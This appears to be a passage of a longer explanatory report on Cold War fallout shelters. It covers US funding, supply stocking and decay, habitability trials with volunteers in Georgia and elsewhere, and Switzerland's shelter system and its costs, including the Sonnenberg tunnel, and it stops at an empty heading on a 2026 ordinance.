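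An attack on the cities would have destroyed many of the best shelters. The suburbs and countryside, where fallout was the main danger, had the fewest. Most people were also away from downtown at night. Representative Martha Griffiths of Michigan said a night attack would spare "nobody but skid row characters, drunks, a few people in hospitals" and perhaps the night shift at the newspapers.

GAO wanted the office to concentrate on the places most likely to receive fallout, but the office replied that the wind could carry it anywhere. Defense Department maps support this answer. They show a hypothetical attack of more than 5,000 megatons on a spring day and the same attack on a fall day. With average winds, lethal or dangerous fallout would have covered about three-quarters of the country, and different winds could have carried it to nearly all the rest. If fallout could land anywhere, the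 office had even less reason to accept a large surplus of shelter space downtown and a shortage everywhere else.

The imbalance worsened in the 1970s, when planners returned to the idea of evacuating cities during a crisis. About 134 million people would have left some 400 high-risk areas for places with 50 million residents and 50 million shelter spaces, so there would have been one space for every 3.7 people.

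The civil defense agency estimated that the existing shelters could save 30 million of the 125 million people who would otherwise die in an all-out attack. The estimate holds only if people would have used the shelters, many of which had no signs.

### What presidents asked for and what Congress gave

The Department of Defense estimated in 1963 that fallout protection for the whole population would cost $2.35 billion, or $48 per life saved. From fiscal year 1962 through 1970, Congress appropriated $979 million for all of the office's work, 43 percent of what presidents had requested.

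| Fiscal year | President's request ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 208 | 208 | 100% |
| 1963 | 757 | 128 | 17% |
| 1964 | 347 | 112 | 32% |
| 1965 | 358 | 105 | 29% |
| 1966 | 194 | 107 | 55% |
| 1967 | 133 | 102 | 77% |
| 1968 | 111 | 86 | 78% |
| 1969 | 77 | 61 | 79% |
| 1970 | 77 | 71 | 92% |

The share in the last column rose because presidents had learned to ask for less, not because Congress was becoming more generous. For fiscal 1969 the Pentagon proposed $160 million, and the White House cut that by more than half before Congress saw it. Over the same nine years, civil defense fell from 0.55 percent of the defense budget to 0.10 percent. Yoshpe considers the indifference of presidents and Congress the most important reason for the program's weakness.

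The most damaging loss was a 1963 bill to create shelters where the survey had found too few. It would have provided $175 million to help schools, hospitals and local governments add nearly 11 million spaces, most of them by ventilating basements at about $12 a person. The House passed the bill that September, but the Senate Armed Services Committee put it off because the government had not yet decided whether to deploy a missile defense, which the committee thought would affect the need for shelters. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had argued that shelters should come first. Bombs exploding on the ground outside a defended city could still kill its people with fallout, so a missile defense might save few additional lives without shelters. The office later asked for a total of $4 million in fiscal 1970 and 1971 to test small payments to builders, but did not get it.

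### Why two weeks

Fallout contains hundreds of radioactive substances. The short-lived ones give off most of the early radiation and soon disappear, so the dose rate drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A good approximation for the first six months is

$$R(t) = R_1\,t^{-1.2}$$

where $t$ is the number of hours since the explosion and $R_1$ is the dose rate at one hour. Since $7^{-1.2}$ is about 0.1, every sevenfold increase in time cuts the rate to a tenth. It is down to a tenth at 7 hours, a hundredth at 49 hours and about a thousandth at two weeks.

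The total dose outdoors between times $a$ and $b$ is the area under that curve:

$$D = \int_a^b R_1\,t^{-1.2}\,dt = 5R_1\left(a^{-0.2} - b^{-0.2}\right)$$

Suppose the rate at one hour is 1,000 roentgens an hour, which is very heavy fallout. A roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure, and around 450 within a few days will kill about half of the people exposed if they get no medical care. Two weeks is 336 hours, and $336^{-1.2}$ is 0.00093, so by then the rate has dropped to about 0.9 roentgens an hour. The dose over that time without shelter is 5,000 × (1 − 0.312), or about 3,400 roentgens. A protection factor of 40 reduces it to 86, which would make few people seriously ill.

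| Time since explosion | Outdoor rate (roentgens an hour) | Outdoor dose since hour 1 | Dose with protection factor 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 97 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 2 days | 9.6 | 2,700 | 68 |
| 1 week | 2.1 | 3,200 | 80 |
| 2 weeks | 0.9 | 3,400 | 86 |

Almost 80 percent of the two-week dose comes in the first two days, so even a bare basement with no supplies would help greatly. But someone who left after three days because the water had run out, and then stayed in the open, would receive another 560 roentgens by the end of the second week, which is a dangerous dose. Going two weeks without food is miserable, but a healthy adult will usually survive it, so water was the most important supply in the shelter.

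The Department of Defense expected people to need one to two weeks of shelter only in the worst areas. Where the fallout was a tenth as heavy, outdoor radiation would drop to the same 0.9 roentgens an hour in about two days.

Resuming normal life after two weeks would not be safe. At 0.9 roentgens an hour, a two-hour trip to fetch water adds less than 2 roentgens, but a full day outdoors adds about 20. Over the following year, the formula gives an outdoor dose of 5,000 × (0.312 − 0.162), or about 750 roentgens. The true dose would be somewhat lower, though still several hundred roentgens, because fallout decays faster than the formula predicts after about six months and rain washes some of it away. A person who spent four hours a day outside and the rest behind a protection factor of 40 would receive about 140 of the 750 roentgens. After two weeks, people could therefore work outdoors only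 for short, rationed periods, and the shelter's food was due to run out at the same time.

### Crackers, drums and kits

The government set aside $123 million to supply the first 50 million people. The standard stock cost $2.42 per person.

| Item | Cost per person |
|---|---|
| Wheat biscuits and a carbohydrate supplement, 10,000 calories | $1.17 |
| Steel drums and liners, to hold 14 quarts of water | $0.44 |
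| Medical kit | $0.25 |
| Sanitation kit | $0.17 |
| Radiation meters | $0.18 |
| Warehousing and transport | $0.21 |

The shelter supplies gave each person about 700 calories a day for two weeks, roughly a third of what an adult normally eats, and a quart of water a day. Volunteers in later shelter trials got by on about as much. The empty water drums could serve as toilets. Two types of meter would have been useful, one to show the dose rate and one to show the total radiation people had received, because people in a basement can't otherwise tell when it is safe to leave.

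By the department's count, the supplies would have filled 50,000 railroad boxcars. More than 100,000 building owners donated the storage space, and about 5,000 local governments were responsible for installing the supplies. The federal government supplied empty drums, which local people had to fill.

Officials were optimistic about how long the food would keep. Paul Visher, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told Congress in 1962 that bulgur, the cracked wheat in some of the biscuits, had proved edible after 3,000 years in an Egyptian pyramid (quoted by Pruitt on the History Channel's website). But the shelter foods were new. *Storage Stability of Civil Defense Shelter Rations* (Cecil and Woodroof, 1967), a report for the Army, explains that the foods stocked from 1962 used new recipes and processes, and that there was little or no information on how well they or their containers would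 last.

Pruitt reports that the biscuit companies made more than 20 billion crackers before production ended in 1964. Staats puts the total delivered to shelters at about 165,000 tons of food and supplies, worth $122 million. The $122 million is almost exactly the sum for the first 50 million people, yet by 1970 the office was counting 103 million spaces as stocked. That works out to just over 3 pounds per space, while 10,000 calories of crackers alone weigh about 5 pounds. The average stocked space therefore probably held about half of the planned supplies, enough for one week instead of two. This fits GAO's finding that many shelters were not stocked to capacity.

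### How the stocks decayed

The toilets failed first. In a 1964 trial with 300 people, Hammes found that the plastic lining of the fiberboard commodes ruptured, even though the supplies were new and the trial lasted only a weekend.

By the mid-1970s the food and medicine had deteriorated too. Military veterinarians inspected a sample of shelters in fiscal 1975 and found that the food was safe to eat but tasted bad. Two years later Staats described most of it as rancid, though still edible. The veterinarians also found that some medicines had lost strength and needed to be replaced, or at least labeled with a warning. Some kits still contained phenobarbital, a sedative, although the civil defense agency had told local directors to remove it to prevent theft. Other shelters that were supposed to be stocked had no supplies.

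GAO auditors visited shelters and found crackers packed between 1962 and 1964. Some of the water barrels were full, but others were empty, which was a more serious failure than stale crackers. The empty barrels may have leaked or never been filled.

Some shelters were so filthy that their supplies hardly mattered. *civil defense fallout shelter years* (2011), a blog about New York's shelters, recounts press reports of sewage, garbage and rats in the basements assigned to people in East Harlem. One resident said that if fallout came, "I'd just run." According to the blog, rotting food in the shelters was a common worry in the city by the late 1970s.

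The radiation meters lasted much better. The Defense Supply Agency tested samples from around the country in fiscal 1974 and 1975 and rated their overall condition as excellent. By then the government had distributed about $46 million worth of the meters, and it paid the full cost of inspecting, repairing and calibrating them.

| Item | Condition in the mid-1970s | Federal support for upkeep |
|---|---|---|
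| Crackers | Edible, but mostly rancid by 1977 | Sample inspections only, no replacement |
| Water drums | Some full, some empty | None reported |
| Medical kits | Some drugs weak, phenobarbital still in some kits | Sample inspections only, no replacement |
| Radiation meters | Excellent overall | Full cost of inspection, repair and calibration |

Paid maintenance was probably not the only reason for the difference, since a metal instrument with a replaceable battery is easier to preserve than a cracker. But it would explain why the meters' condition was known. The civil defense agency did not even know how many shelters still had food.

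Local civil defense directors were responsible for inspecting the shelters, but many had stopped. The auditors visited eight Massachusetts communities that had told the agency their directors would inspect shelters in fiscal 1976. Five of the directors said they had not done so routinely for some time, and two of the other three kept no records. Only one of four communities in New York State compared its remaining supplies with the original inventory, and it was about to cut its civil defense staff from eight people to three.

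Nobody was responsible for rotating the food, which would have meant using up old crackers and buying new ones. The federal government had bought the stocks, but the communities now owned them, and the buildings where they were stored usually belonged to someone else. Some communities gave their supplies away overseas. At the former Boston Naval Shipyard, auditors looked for stocks meant for more than 24,000 people and found none. The city's civil defense director said that the Navy had been responsible for them and had not told him when they were removed. Switzerland, by contrast, made shelter maintenance a legal duty.

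Federal support ended in stages. The agency stopped buying food and kits because of tight budgets and planned to end the veterinary inspections in fiscal 1977. By May 1977 it had also stopped buying new meters, though it still paid for batteries and spare parts. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 Office of Technology Assessment study reproduced by Atomic Archive, states that the supplies had passed their shelf life and that communities would restock during a crisis.

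Staats had already pointed out the flaw in this plan. People were to leave the cities if a crisis lasted long enough, and to use the nearest shelter only if an attack came with little warning, when nobody would have time to collect groceries or put up signs. The agency's regional officials agreed but would not require communities to stock shelters in advance. Almost none of the communities the auditors visited had a plan for stocking them in a crisis either. FEMA, which took over civil defense in 1979, continued to rely on last-minute stocking and issued a new edition of the instructions, *Guidance for development of an emergency fallout shelter stocking plan* (1983).

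As late as June 1990, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, federal plans would have sent 45,400 people from Fairfax County, outside Washington, on a five-hour drive to Greenbrier County, West Virginia. The government had set aside no food or shelter for them and expected them to bring their own tents, medicine and other supplies. The bunker it kept stocked for Congress was in the same county. In 1994 Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, the law behind the shelter program, and moved the act's remaining provisions into the law on disaster relief.

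## Experiments on living in shelters

Researchers had begun shutting volunteers in mock shelters before workers started stocking the public shelters in 1962, but nobody had yet tested whether a crowd of strangers could live on the supplies for two weeks. By the end of 1966, the researchers had a fair idea of what made people want to leave.

### Pittsburgh and Bethesda

*Report on Project Hideaway* (1959) describes one of the earliest trials, in which a family of five spent 14 days in a simulated family shelter. The children were six, three and a half, and not quite two. The problems that arose were physical, such as heat, stale air, smells and humidity, and none was serious enough to end the trial.

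In 1960 the American Institute for Research, in Pittsburgh, confined four groups of 30 people aged 7 to 72, three of them for a week and one for two weeks. Each person had about 8 square feet, two-thirds the area of one of the bunks, which were stacked three high. The researchers had planned to vary the amount of space, but pilot groups coped so well in the smallest room that the researchers varied the temperature instead (Altman, Smith and colleagues, 1960, *Psychological and Social Adjustment in a Simulated Shelter*). They also put 41 people, including visitors, in the two-week group's room for 20 hours, and the visitors thought they could have stood it for two or three days.

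The Navy's test shelter at Bethesda, Maryland, was a buried steel hut, 25 feet by 48, with 50 bunks that 100 men used in shifts. *Studies of the Bureau of Yards and Docks Protective Shelter* (Ramskill, Bogardus and colleagues, 1962) reports a two-day trial that began on January 31, 1962, and a two-week trial that began on February 17. The researchers mainly wanted to test the equipment, so doctors and psychologists screened the volunteers to find men who would cause no trouble. The men in the longer trial were fresh from basic training, according to DVIDS, the military's news service.

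The participants ate crackers and soup amounting to about 1,800 calories a day, more than twice the public shelter ration, and still lost enough weight for the researchers to call the diet marginal. They could drink as much as they liked but could not wash. They complained most about the food, the lack of washing water, the crowding, the dirt and each other. Most of the equipment worked well, but the diesel generator did not.

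### Heat before hunger

A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, so 100 people warm a shelter as much as ten small electric heaters would. If the ventilation carried all of that away as warm air, the air would heat up on its way through by

$$\Delta T = \frac{Q}{\rho c V}$$

where $Q$ is the heat from one person, $V$ is the airflow per person, and $\rho c$ is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of air by one degree Celsius, about 1,200 joules. The federal minimum was 3 cubic feet of fresh air per person per minute. At that rate the formula gives a rise of more than 100°F. No shelter would get that hot, because the walls absorb some heat and people lose much of theirs by sweating. But the sweat makes the air humid, and in humid air sweating cools people less. A supply of air that is ample for breathing can therefore be far too small for cooling.

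The Bethesda blower could deliver up to 6 cubic feet per man per minute, which corresponds to a temperature rise of about 53°F. This was useful in winter, when air came in at 12°F to 55°F. The shelter had no heater, and the crew kept it between 70°F and 80°F by adjusting the airflow. Temperature was among the men's smallest complaints. On a hot August day, the same blower would have brought in air that was already warmer than the men wanted. The Navy studied this problem in a summer trial later that year, but the report on it, Bogardus (1968), in *Studies of Naval Facilities Engineering Command protective shelter*, did not appear until March 1968.

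In the Pittsburgh team's earlier pilot trial with 27 people, the effective temperature, an index that combines heat, humidity and air movement, rose to about 83°F. The federal guideline allowed up to 85°F. Within 44 hours people were sweating heavily and had headaches, nausea and raised body temperatures, and many found it hard to concentrate. Altman and colleagues kept their later "hot" groups somewhat cooler, but heat and humidity still ranked as the worst discomfort in those groups.

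Hunger never became as urgent as heat in any of these trials. In the later Georgia studies, people generally ate less than their allotment, even when they had no other food. A crowded shelter in summer would therefore probably have become unbearably hot well before the food ran out, especially if the power failed and the fans stopped. Nobody measured how long a mixed population could last in such conditions. When Hammes put 300 people aged 3 to 66 in a shelter in the summer of 1964, he kept it comfortably ventilated because exposing them to heat stress without thorough medical examinations would have been unsafe.

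### Ten studies in Georgia

Hammes ran the largest series of trials, at the University of Georgia, for the Office of Civil Defense. Participants were between nine months and 73 years old and used the standard federal supplies. Small groups lived in a plywood room in the psychology building, where staff watched them through one-way glass. Larger groups used a campus basement and a building in downtown Athens. Anyone could leave, and Hammes reported in 1966 that 214 of the 1,742 participants, or 12 percent, had left.

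| Study | Start | People | Length | Square feet each | Left early | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 1962 | 30 | 4 days | 8 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | February 1963 | 30 | 2 weeks | 8 | 5 | 17% |
| 3 | April 1963 | 30 | 2 weeks | 8 | 2 | 7% |
| 4 | July 1963 | 30 | 1 week | 6 | 12 | 40% |
| 5 | February 1964 | 30 | 2 weeks | 8 | 8 | 27% |
| 6 | July 1964 | 300 | weekend | 10 | 0 | 0% |
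| 7 | June 1965 | 307 | 1 week | 10 | 62 | 20% |
| 8 | September 1965 | 321 | weekend | 10 | 8 | 2% |
| 9 | April 1966 | 160 | weekend | 6 to 7 | 22 | 14% |
| 10 | July 1966 | 504 | weekend | 8 | 87 | 17% |

The first group had the harshest conditions. They slept on bare concrete, had no tobacco, and had agreed to eat as little as possible. The fourth group had 28 children and two adults. Eleven of the children left, mostly because they were homesick. The shelter manager, an elementary school principal who could not control the children, also left.

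The third group had nothing but crackers to eat and no clocks, yet only two people left during the two weeks. They were a woman who had concealed a pregnancy and a boy who did not get along with the group. The rest held a square dance, a mock wedding, a mock divorce trial and a farewell banquet. Just before their release they estimated, on average, that they could have stayed another 21 days, compared with two days for the first group.

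### Why people left

The length of the stay explains little of the difference between studies in how many people left. The three two-week studies together lost 17 percent of their participants, about the same share as the tenth study lost in a weekend. Most people who left did so within the first 48 hours, which would have been the worst time to leave in a real attack because the fallout would have been at its strongest.

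Space seems to have mattered more to whether people stayed. In the two weekend studies that gave people 10 square feet each, 8 of 621 left, compared with 109 of 664 in the two that gave them less. Heat does not explain the difference. On an index of temperature and humidity, the eighth study averaged 78°F, the tenth 75°F and the ninth only 70°F. From the seventh study on, people could also bring their own bedding, and their air mattresses and cots took up floor space they needed for walking.

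The departure counts overstate how many people wanted to leave, because families tended to leave together. In the ninth study, 22 people left because 12 were unhappy. Parents often gave their children's distress as the reason, though Hammes noticed that the children often seemed content to stay. Only 32 of the 214 departures were on medical advice.

Hammes attributed the sixth study's perfect record largely to its 11 trained managers, who kept people busy and urged them to stay the whole weekend. Altman and colleagues also found less conflict in groups with a trained leader. The later Georgia groups had to run themselves with a handbook. Before the eighth study, Hammes spent ten minutes telling the participants that they would be in charge and that nearly every adult would have a job, and only eight left early. But many more people left the ninth and tenth studies after hearing much the same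 talk, so a good briefing probably could not make up for crowding.

These comparisons are all weaker than the number of participants suggests. Altman and colleagues warned that, in their own trials, one very good or very bad leader could affect everyone in a shelter, so each group is closer to a single case than to 30 independent ones. Counted this way, the Georgia series has ten cases, and they differed in several ways at once. In the seventh study, people who stayed had been through more family troubles, such as deaths, divorces and unemployment, than those who left. Hammes suspected that hardship had prepared them, but the pattern did not recur in the ninth or tenth study.

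### Toilets, water and sleep

Across the ten studies, at least a third of the participants named each of these as a major discomfort: lack of washing, chemical toilets, lack of space, poor sleep, temperature and smells. The toilets smelled and sometimes leaked. In one study, someone mopped the toilet area and then used the same mop in the rest of the shelter.

The siphon for getting water out of the drums kept failing, so people dipped cups into the drinking water and got their fingers in it. This did not make the healthy volunteers ill, but real occupants might have included people who were vomiting from radiation sickness, had less resistance to infection and could not wash.

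Some of the crackers caused gas and thirst. Many small children refused them and ate only the accompanying candy, which made some sick. In the sixth study, the most popular items in the medical kit were aspirin and the sedative phenobarbital.

Hammes also checked whether people could fill the water drums at the last minute, because some drums in local shelters were empty. Two men who knew the job took just under three and a half minutes per drum, and the water was still fit for emergency use after 90 days. Each drum held 17.5 gallons, enough for five people for two weeks. Two men with one hose would have needed about three and a half hours to fill the 60 drums for a 300-person shelter, which is feasible in a slow crisis but not after a missile warning.

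### The evidence on psychological harm

The first five Georgia groups took tests of intelligence, personality or both before and after confinement. Their mental abilities did not decline, and the only significant personality change was in the men of the first group, who showed signs of mild depression and worry after four nights on concrete. Morale in the two-week groups was lowest at the end of the first week and then recovered. Hammes concluded that healthy men, women and children could endure two weeks of severe austerity without physical or psychological harm. They lost weight but usually regained it within two weeks.

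That conclusion is reasonable for the people he studied, but they were a favorable sample. Doctors had screened them, and 15 of the 90 participants in the two-week studies had left early. The tests were also given too soon after release to detect delayed effects. The questionnaires were similarly biased because they left out people who had quit. Of those who answered just before release, 74 percent said they would volunteer again. If all 214 people who left early had answered no, the figure would have been about 61 percent.

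### How much the trials say about a real attack

The volunteers knew that their homes were still standing and when they would go back to them. Altman and colleagues acknowledged that their subjects knew it was not "the real thing." Most were also sympathetic to civil defense. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the number who left. Many people who left the trials because they were uncomfortable would have stayed inside for fear of radiation, but people whose children or spouses were somewhere else would have had a much stronger reason to go out than any volunteer had. Hammes asked whether to post a guard at the exit and whether the guard should hold people by force, but he could not answer either question from his studies.

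The groups were also too small to represent most of the program. In 1964, shelters for fewer than 500 people made up 73 percent of the facilities but held 14 percent of the spaces. More than half of the spaces were in shelters for 3,000 or more, and no trial in the Georgia series came near that size. The series ended in August 1967 with a test of 1,000 volunteers, very few of whom left early, according to Atomic Theater, a website that covers civil defense films.

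Researchers tried several ways of making the danger feel real. In one Pittsburgh pilot trial, the shelter radio broadcast five warnings of an imminent attack, about ten minutes apart, and then the staff cut the power to simulate the explosion. The occupants, who worked for the institute, either joked about it or paid little attention. In Georgia, the staff wired a radiation meter in the shelter to one in the control room so that they could send readings to it. *An Experimental Analysis of Selected Problems of Large-Shelter Management* (Hale, Meagley and colleagues, 1966) covers environmental threats and life in small shelters under stress.

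In 1963 the Navy confined 33 officers without warning. Surprise removes the bias of using volunteers and prevents people from packing or saying goodbye. But the officers could still be confident that the Navy would let them out alive. Experimenters may use only harmless threats, and most subjects will work that out.

*Historical Incidents of Extreme Overcrowding* (Biderman, Louria and Bacchus, 1963), a study for the Office of Civil Defense, covers cases in which the danger was real. These cases are a useful check on the trials because no experimenter was watching over the people involved, though the conditions were seldom close to those in a stocked shelter.

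### Months and years

A refuge meant to outlast a longer catastrophe would need people who could live together for months or years. *Analysis of Adjustment Dimensions in Small Confined Groups*, a 1962 study of Antarctic station crews, found that leaders and colleagues valued compatibility at least as much as good work. Selecting occupants only for their skills might therefore be a mistake.

The longest simulation of a space flight, Mars-500, kept six men in a sealed set of modules in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. Staff delayed their messages to imitate the distance to Mars. All six men finished. The sleep researcher Mathias Basner and colleagues monitored them throughout and found that they moved less and slept and rested more as the months passed. One man, a sixth of the workforce, reported symptoms of depression in almost every week of the mission. Two others accounted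 for most of the conflicts, and two showed no psychological trouble. The crew reported far more conflicts with mission control than with one another. A two-week trial would not have shown any of this clearly.

Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses and living quarters in Arizona, kept eight people inside for two years from September 1991. They grew most of their own food and were often hungry. They split into two hostile factions, but they kept the place running. One woman left briefly for surgery on an injured finger. When the oxygen fell to a level found high in the mountains, the managers pumped more in.

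People in a refuge cut off by a disaster could not get a surgeon or oxygen from outside. They might also include children, old people and the recently bereaved, whereas Mars-500 in Moscow and Biosphere 2 in Arizona used healthy adults who had competed for a place. Those crews knew the date they would come out, and any member could have quit earlier. Researchers could run a longer trial or admit families, but they could not ethically convince subjects that the outside world had been destroyed, or refuse to let them out.

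## Switzerland's shelter place for every resident

Switzerland plans for about one square meter of shelter per resident, only slightly more than the volunteers in Georgia had. The shelters have reinforced concrete walls and are often in the basement of the resident's own building. According to BABS, the federal civil protection office, some 370,000 private and public shelters have room in principle for the whole population of about nine million.

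### Build or pay

In 1959 Swiss voters added the protection of civilians to the constitution, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Switzerland prepares to survive a nuclear war*. A law of March 1962 organized local civil defense. A second law in October 1963 created the duty to build private and public shelters, according to the city of Lucerne's 2005 report *Redimensionierung, Umnutzung und Rückbau der Grossschutzraumanlage „Sonnenbergtunnel“*. Municipalities had to provide public shelters in busy areas and wherever owners could not build their own.

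Because the duty applied to new construction, shelter coverage grew only as fast as the country built. In 1982 there were 4.75 million places for 6.3 million people, or 75 percent. By 2022 there were 9.3 million places for 8.7 million people, or 107 percent, according to BABS's *Konzept Schutzbauten* (2023), the federal plan for the shelters' future. But areas with many vacation homes have too many shelters, old city centers have too few, and five cantons fall short overall. A place counts only if the resident can normally walk to it within 30 minutes, or 60 in difficult terrain.

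Today an owner who builds housing must include a shelter only if the municipality is short of places and, normally, the building has at least 38 rooms, which corresponds to 25 places. Other owners pay the canton a fee for each place they do not build. Since January 2026 the fee has been 1,400 Swiss francs, about $1,570 at the exchange rate of late 2024. Cantons use the money to build public shelters and renew old ones, and they must have every shelter inspected at least every ten years.

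### Inside the concrete box

The federal building standard, *Technische Weisungen für den Pflicht-Schutzraumbau* (Bundesamt für Zivilschutz, 1984), requires that shelter occupants survive a nuclear explosion at the distance where its overpressure has fallen to 1 bar. That pressure is nearly three times what wrecks an ordinary house but a small fraction of what Cheyenne Mountain is rated to withstand. The shelter must also withstand near misses by conventional weapons and keep out chemical and biological agents.

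| Bomb exploding on the ground | Distance at which pressure falls to 1 bar | Area inside that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 0.6 km | 1 sq km |
| 100 kilotons | 1.2 km | 5 sq km |
| 1 megaton | 2.6 km | 21 sq km |
| 10 megatons | 5.6 km | 99 sq km |

The standard includes a photograph of a concrete building a few hundred meters from the center of the Hiroshima explosion, with a caption stating that people in a Swiss shelter there would have survived. But according to the standard's own table, the blast pressure at Hiroshima didn't fall to 1 bar until about 800 meters. Either the engineers expected shelters to withstand more than their design pressure, or the caption was optimistic.

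A typical shelter is a plain concrete room for up to 50 people. It has an armored door and an escape tube or emergency exit that comes up clear of the building's rubble. Larger shelters consist of several such rooms behind an airlock. A blower draws air in through the escape tube, past a valve that closes against blast, and through a gas filter. In the smallest shelters, the blower can only be cranked by hand. Shelters with 800 or more places have their own generators, protected against electromagnetic pulse.

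BABS calculates that a unit filtering 2,400 cubic meters of air an hour could in theory supply 800 people. Each person would get 3 cubic meters an hour, about 60 percent of the American minimum, so a full Swiss shelter would probably have the same heat problems as the American test shelters.

Since 1987 the law has required shelters to have bunks and dry toilets, but not food. The government advises households to keep a week's supply of food and nine liters of water per person, and people would bring what they had to the shelter. BABS considers it technically possible to stay inside for weeks, but now plans for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days.

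### Cellars, wine and skis

Most of the time a Swiss shelter is a cellar. Owners can store wine and old furniture in it, or use it as a hobby room or archive, provided they leave the concrete, doors and ventilation alone. Building shelters as cellars spread the cost of the system over decades and over everyone who built or bought a home. Owners would have dug a cellar anyway, so the shelter added only the cost of thicker concrete, special doors and a blower. Everyday use also gave them a reason to keep the room dry, clean and accessible, whereas nobody in particular had looked after the American stocks.

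Owners have five days to clear out a shelter and set up the bunks. This fits poorly with the 1984 standard, which was written for attacks with weapons of mass destruction that came with very little warning. The government's answer, as it told parliament in March 1987, was to order residents into the shelters as a precaution once the threat had reached a certain level, according to a record published by Entscheidsuche (1987). Congress's move to the Greenbrier also depended on a crisis that developed slowly. But a Swiss family caught by surprise could still go downstairs to an uncleared shelter and be protected by the same concrete.

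Everyday use of the shelters did less to maintain their equipment. Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (2024) describes an inspection of a shelter under an apartment block in the village of Bercher. The armored door was stuck, and the escape tunnel led to a deep manhole with no ladder. The inspectors declared the shelter unusable and gave the owner a year to fix it or pay for places in a public one.

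Inspectors can spot a missing ladder, but they can't tell by looking whether a sealed gas filter still works, so the government now wants most components replaced after 40 years, even if they look sound. VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the defense ministry's explanation of the new rules, states that BABS has no reliable figures on the age and condition of the shelters. The 107 percent therefore includes some places that are not usable now but could be restored at reasonable cost.

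### What it costs and who pays

Le News says only that Switzerland has spent "billions of francs" since 1962. A government consultation paper published by Demokratis gives a better guide, estimating that replacing all the country's protective structures would cost more than CHF 12 billion. That is consistent with 9.3 million places at CHF 1,400 each, which comes to about CHF 13 billion. This is less than the United States spent on the Doomsday Project, in today's money.

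| Item | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| One new place, beyond the cost of an ordinary cellar | CHF 1,400 on average | Building owner |
| New ventilation for a shelter of up to 50 places | CHF 3,500 to 5,000 | Fee funds |
| One place in a converted command post | CHF 500 to 1,000 | Largely fee funds |
| Renewing command posts and civil defense stations | CHF 9 million a year, rising to 15 million by 2029 | Federal government |
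| Keeping those posts ready for use | About CHF 5.5 million a year | Federal government |

Building owners pay most of the cost. In *Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine*, Herzog (2022) reports that BABS estimated the country was adding about 50,000 places a year. At CHF 1,400 each, those places cost CHF 70 million a year. The fee funds were also growing by CHF 40 million to 50 million a year, so owners were paying at least CHF 110 million a year, while the federal government paid about CHF 14.5 million. Together, these payments come to about CHF 14 a year for each resident, excluding cantonal and municipal spending on upkeep.

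### Twenty thousand people in a road tunnel

In the 1960s Lucerne was short of shelters, especially in the old town, where owners could not be made to build them. A new highway was about to pass through the Sonnenberg, a hill beside the city, in two tunnels about 1.5 kilometers long. A consultant told the city that the tunnels were ideal for sheltering 20,000 people, and 53.8 percent of voters approved the plan in June 1969.

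Swissinfo's *Lucerne says goodbye to the Cold War* puts the full cost of the city's shelter at CHF 40 million, or CHF 2,000 a place in the money of the time, and federal subsidies covered much of it. The city's net share was CHF 5.9 million. When it opened in 1976, it was the largest civilian shelter in the world. Four concrete doors, each 1.5 meters thick and weighing 350 tonnes, would have sealed the tunnels. A seven-story cavern between the tunnels held a command post, a hospital, a radio studio and cells for 16 prisoners. About 700 civil defense staff would have worked there. The engines had fuel for two weeks. The 20,000 occupants would have lived in units of 64, with dry toilets, rationed water and no way to heat the food they had brought.

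The city tested the plan once, in a 1987 exercise called Ameise (Ant). Civil defense crews were to set up 10,000 bunks in one of the two tunnels within a week. The trolleys carrying the bunks got stuck in the corridors. Herzog reports that one of the four large doors would not close properly. According to Structurae, an engineering database, closing all four took 24 hours. Crews could not have set up all 20,000 beds in a reasonable time.

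This trial tested only the building, and managing the people living in it was probably the harder problem. "Looking after people is almost impossible on this scale," Moritz Boschung of the civil protection office told Swissinfo. Later shelters held 3,000 people at most. The Swiss National Museum's *shelters a swiss phenomenon* (2022) similarly criticizes the engineers for overlooking the simple facts of everyday life.

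Lucerne cut the official capacity to 17,000 after the exercise. In 1998 a working group found that keeping the shelter would cost CHF 10 million in repairs and CHF 250,000 a year in upkeep, while closing it completely might require the city to repay about CHF 30 million in subsidies. The group recommended giving up the tunnels and fitting 2,000 places into the cavern. In September 2005 the city council approved CHF 4.99 million for the work, all of which it could recover from fees and federal contributions. This left Lucerne 3,855 places short, which it expected to make up within ten years. According to Herzog, the smaller shelter can take in its 2,000 people within 24 hours.

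Sonnenberg was a dual-use shelter like the cellars, but its everyday use made it hard to prepare. A family can empty a cellar and refill it in a weekend, whereas preparing Sonnenberg meant closing a main north–south highway. The city could therefore hardly practice, and in a crisis officials would have had good reason to delay the order.

### Too small to keep

About 100,000 Swiss shelters are in single-family houses, according to Swissinfo. Many have a hand-cranked blower, the VA 20, which is over 40 years old and no longer made. The 2023 plan proposed closing shelters with seven places or fewer wherever possible.

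The arithmetic supports this. Under federal guidelines, renewing a shelter of up to 25 places costs too much if it exceeds 30 percent of the extra cost of building one. For a shelter with $n$ places and the cheapest new ventilation, that happens when

$$3{,}500 > 0.3 \times 1{,}400 \times n$$

or when $n$ is 8 or less. Small shelters cost more per place to build than the average used here, so the real limit is a little lower, close to the seven places in the plan.

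Closing all 100,000 small shelters would remove at most 700,000 places, slightly more than the national surplus of 2022. After the plan reached the press, Appenzell Ausserrhoden's cantonal notice *Informationen zu Presseberichten* (2023) told residents that larger shelters would have to replace the lost places first. BABS now says it does not intend to abolish small shelters altogether, and owners may keep and use shelters that no longer count officially.

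By then the shelters had become popular again. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, residents called civil defense offices to ask where their places were. The office in the canton of Vaud also had to turn down requests from French citizens, and the association that gives tours of Sonnenberg got calls too. Planners had not made owners of shelters built before 1987 install bunks, because after the Cold War they assumed they would have several years' warning of a war.

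### The 2026 ordinance

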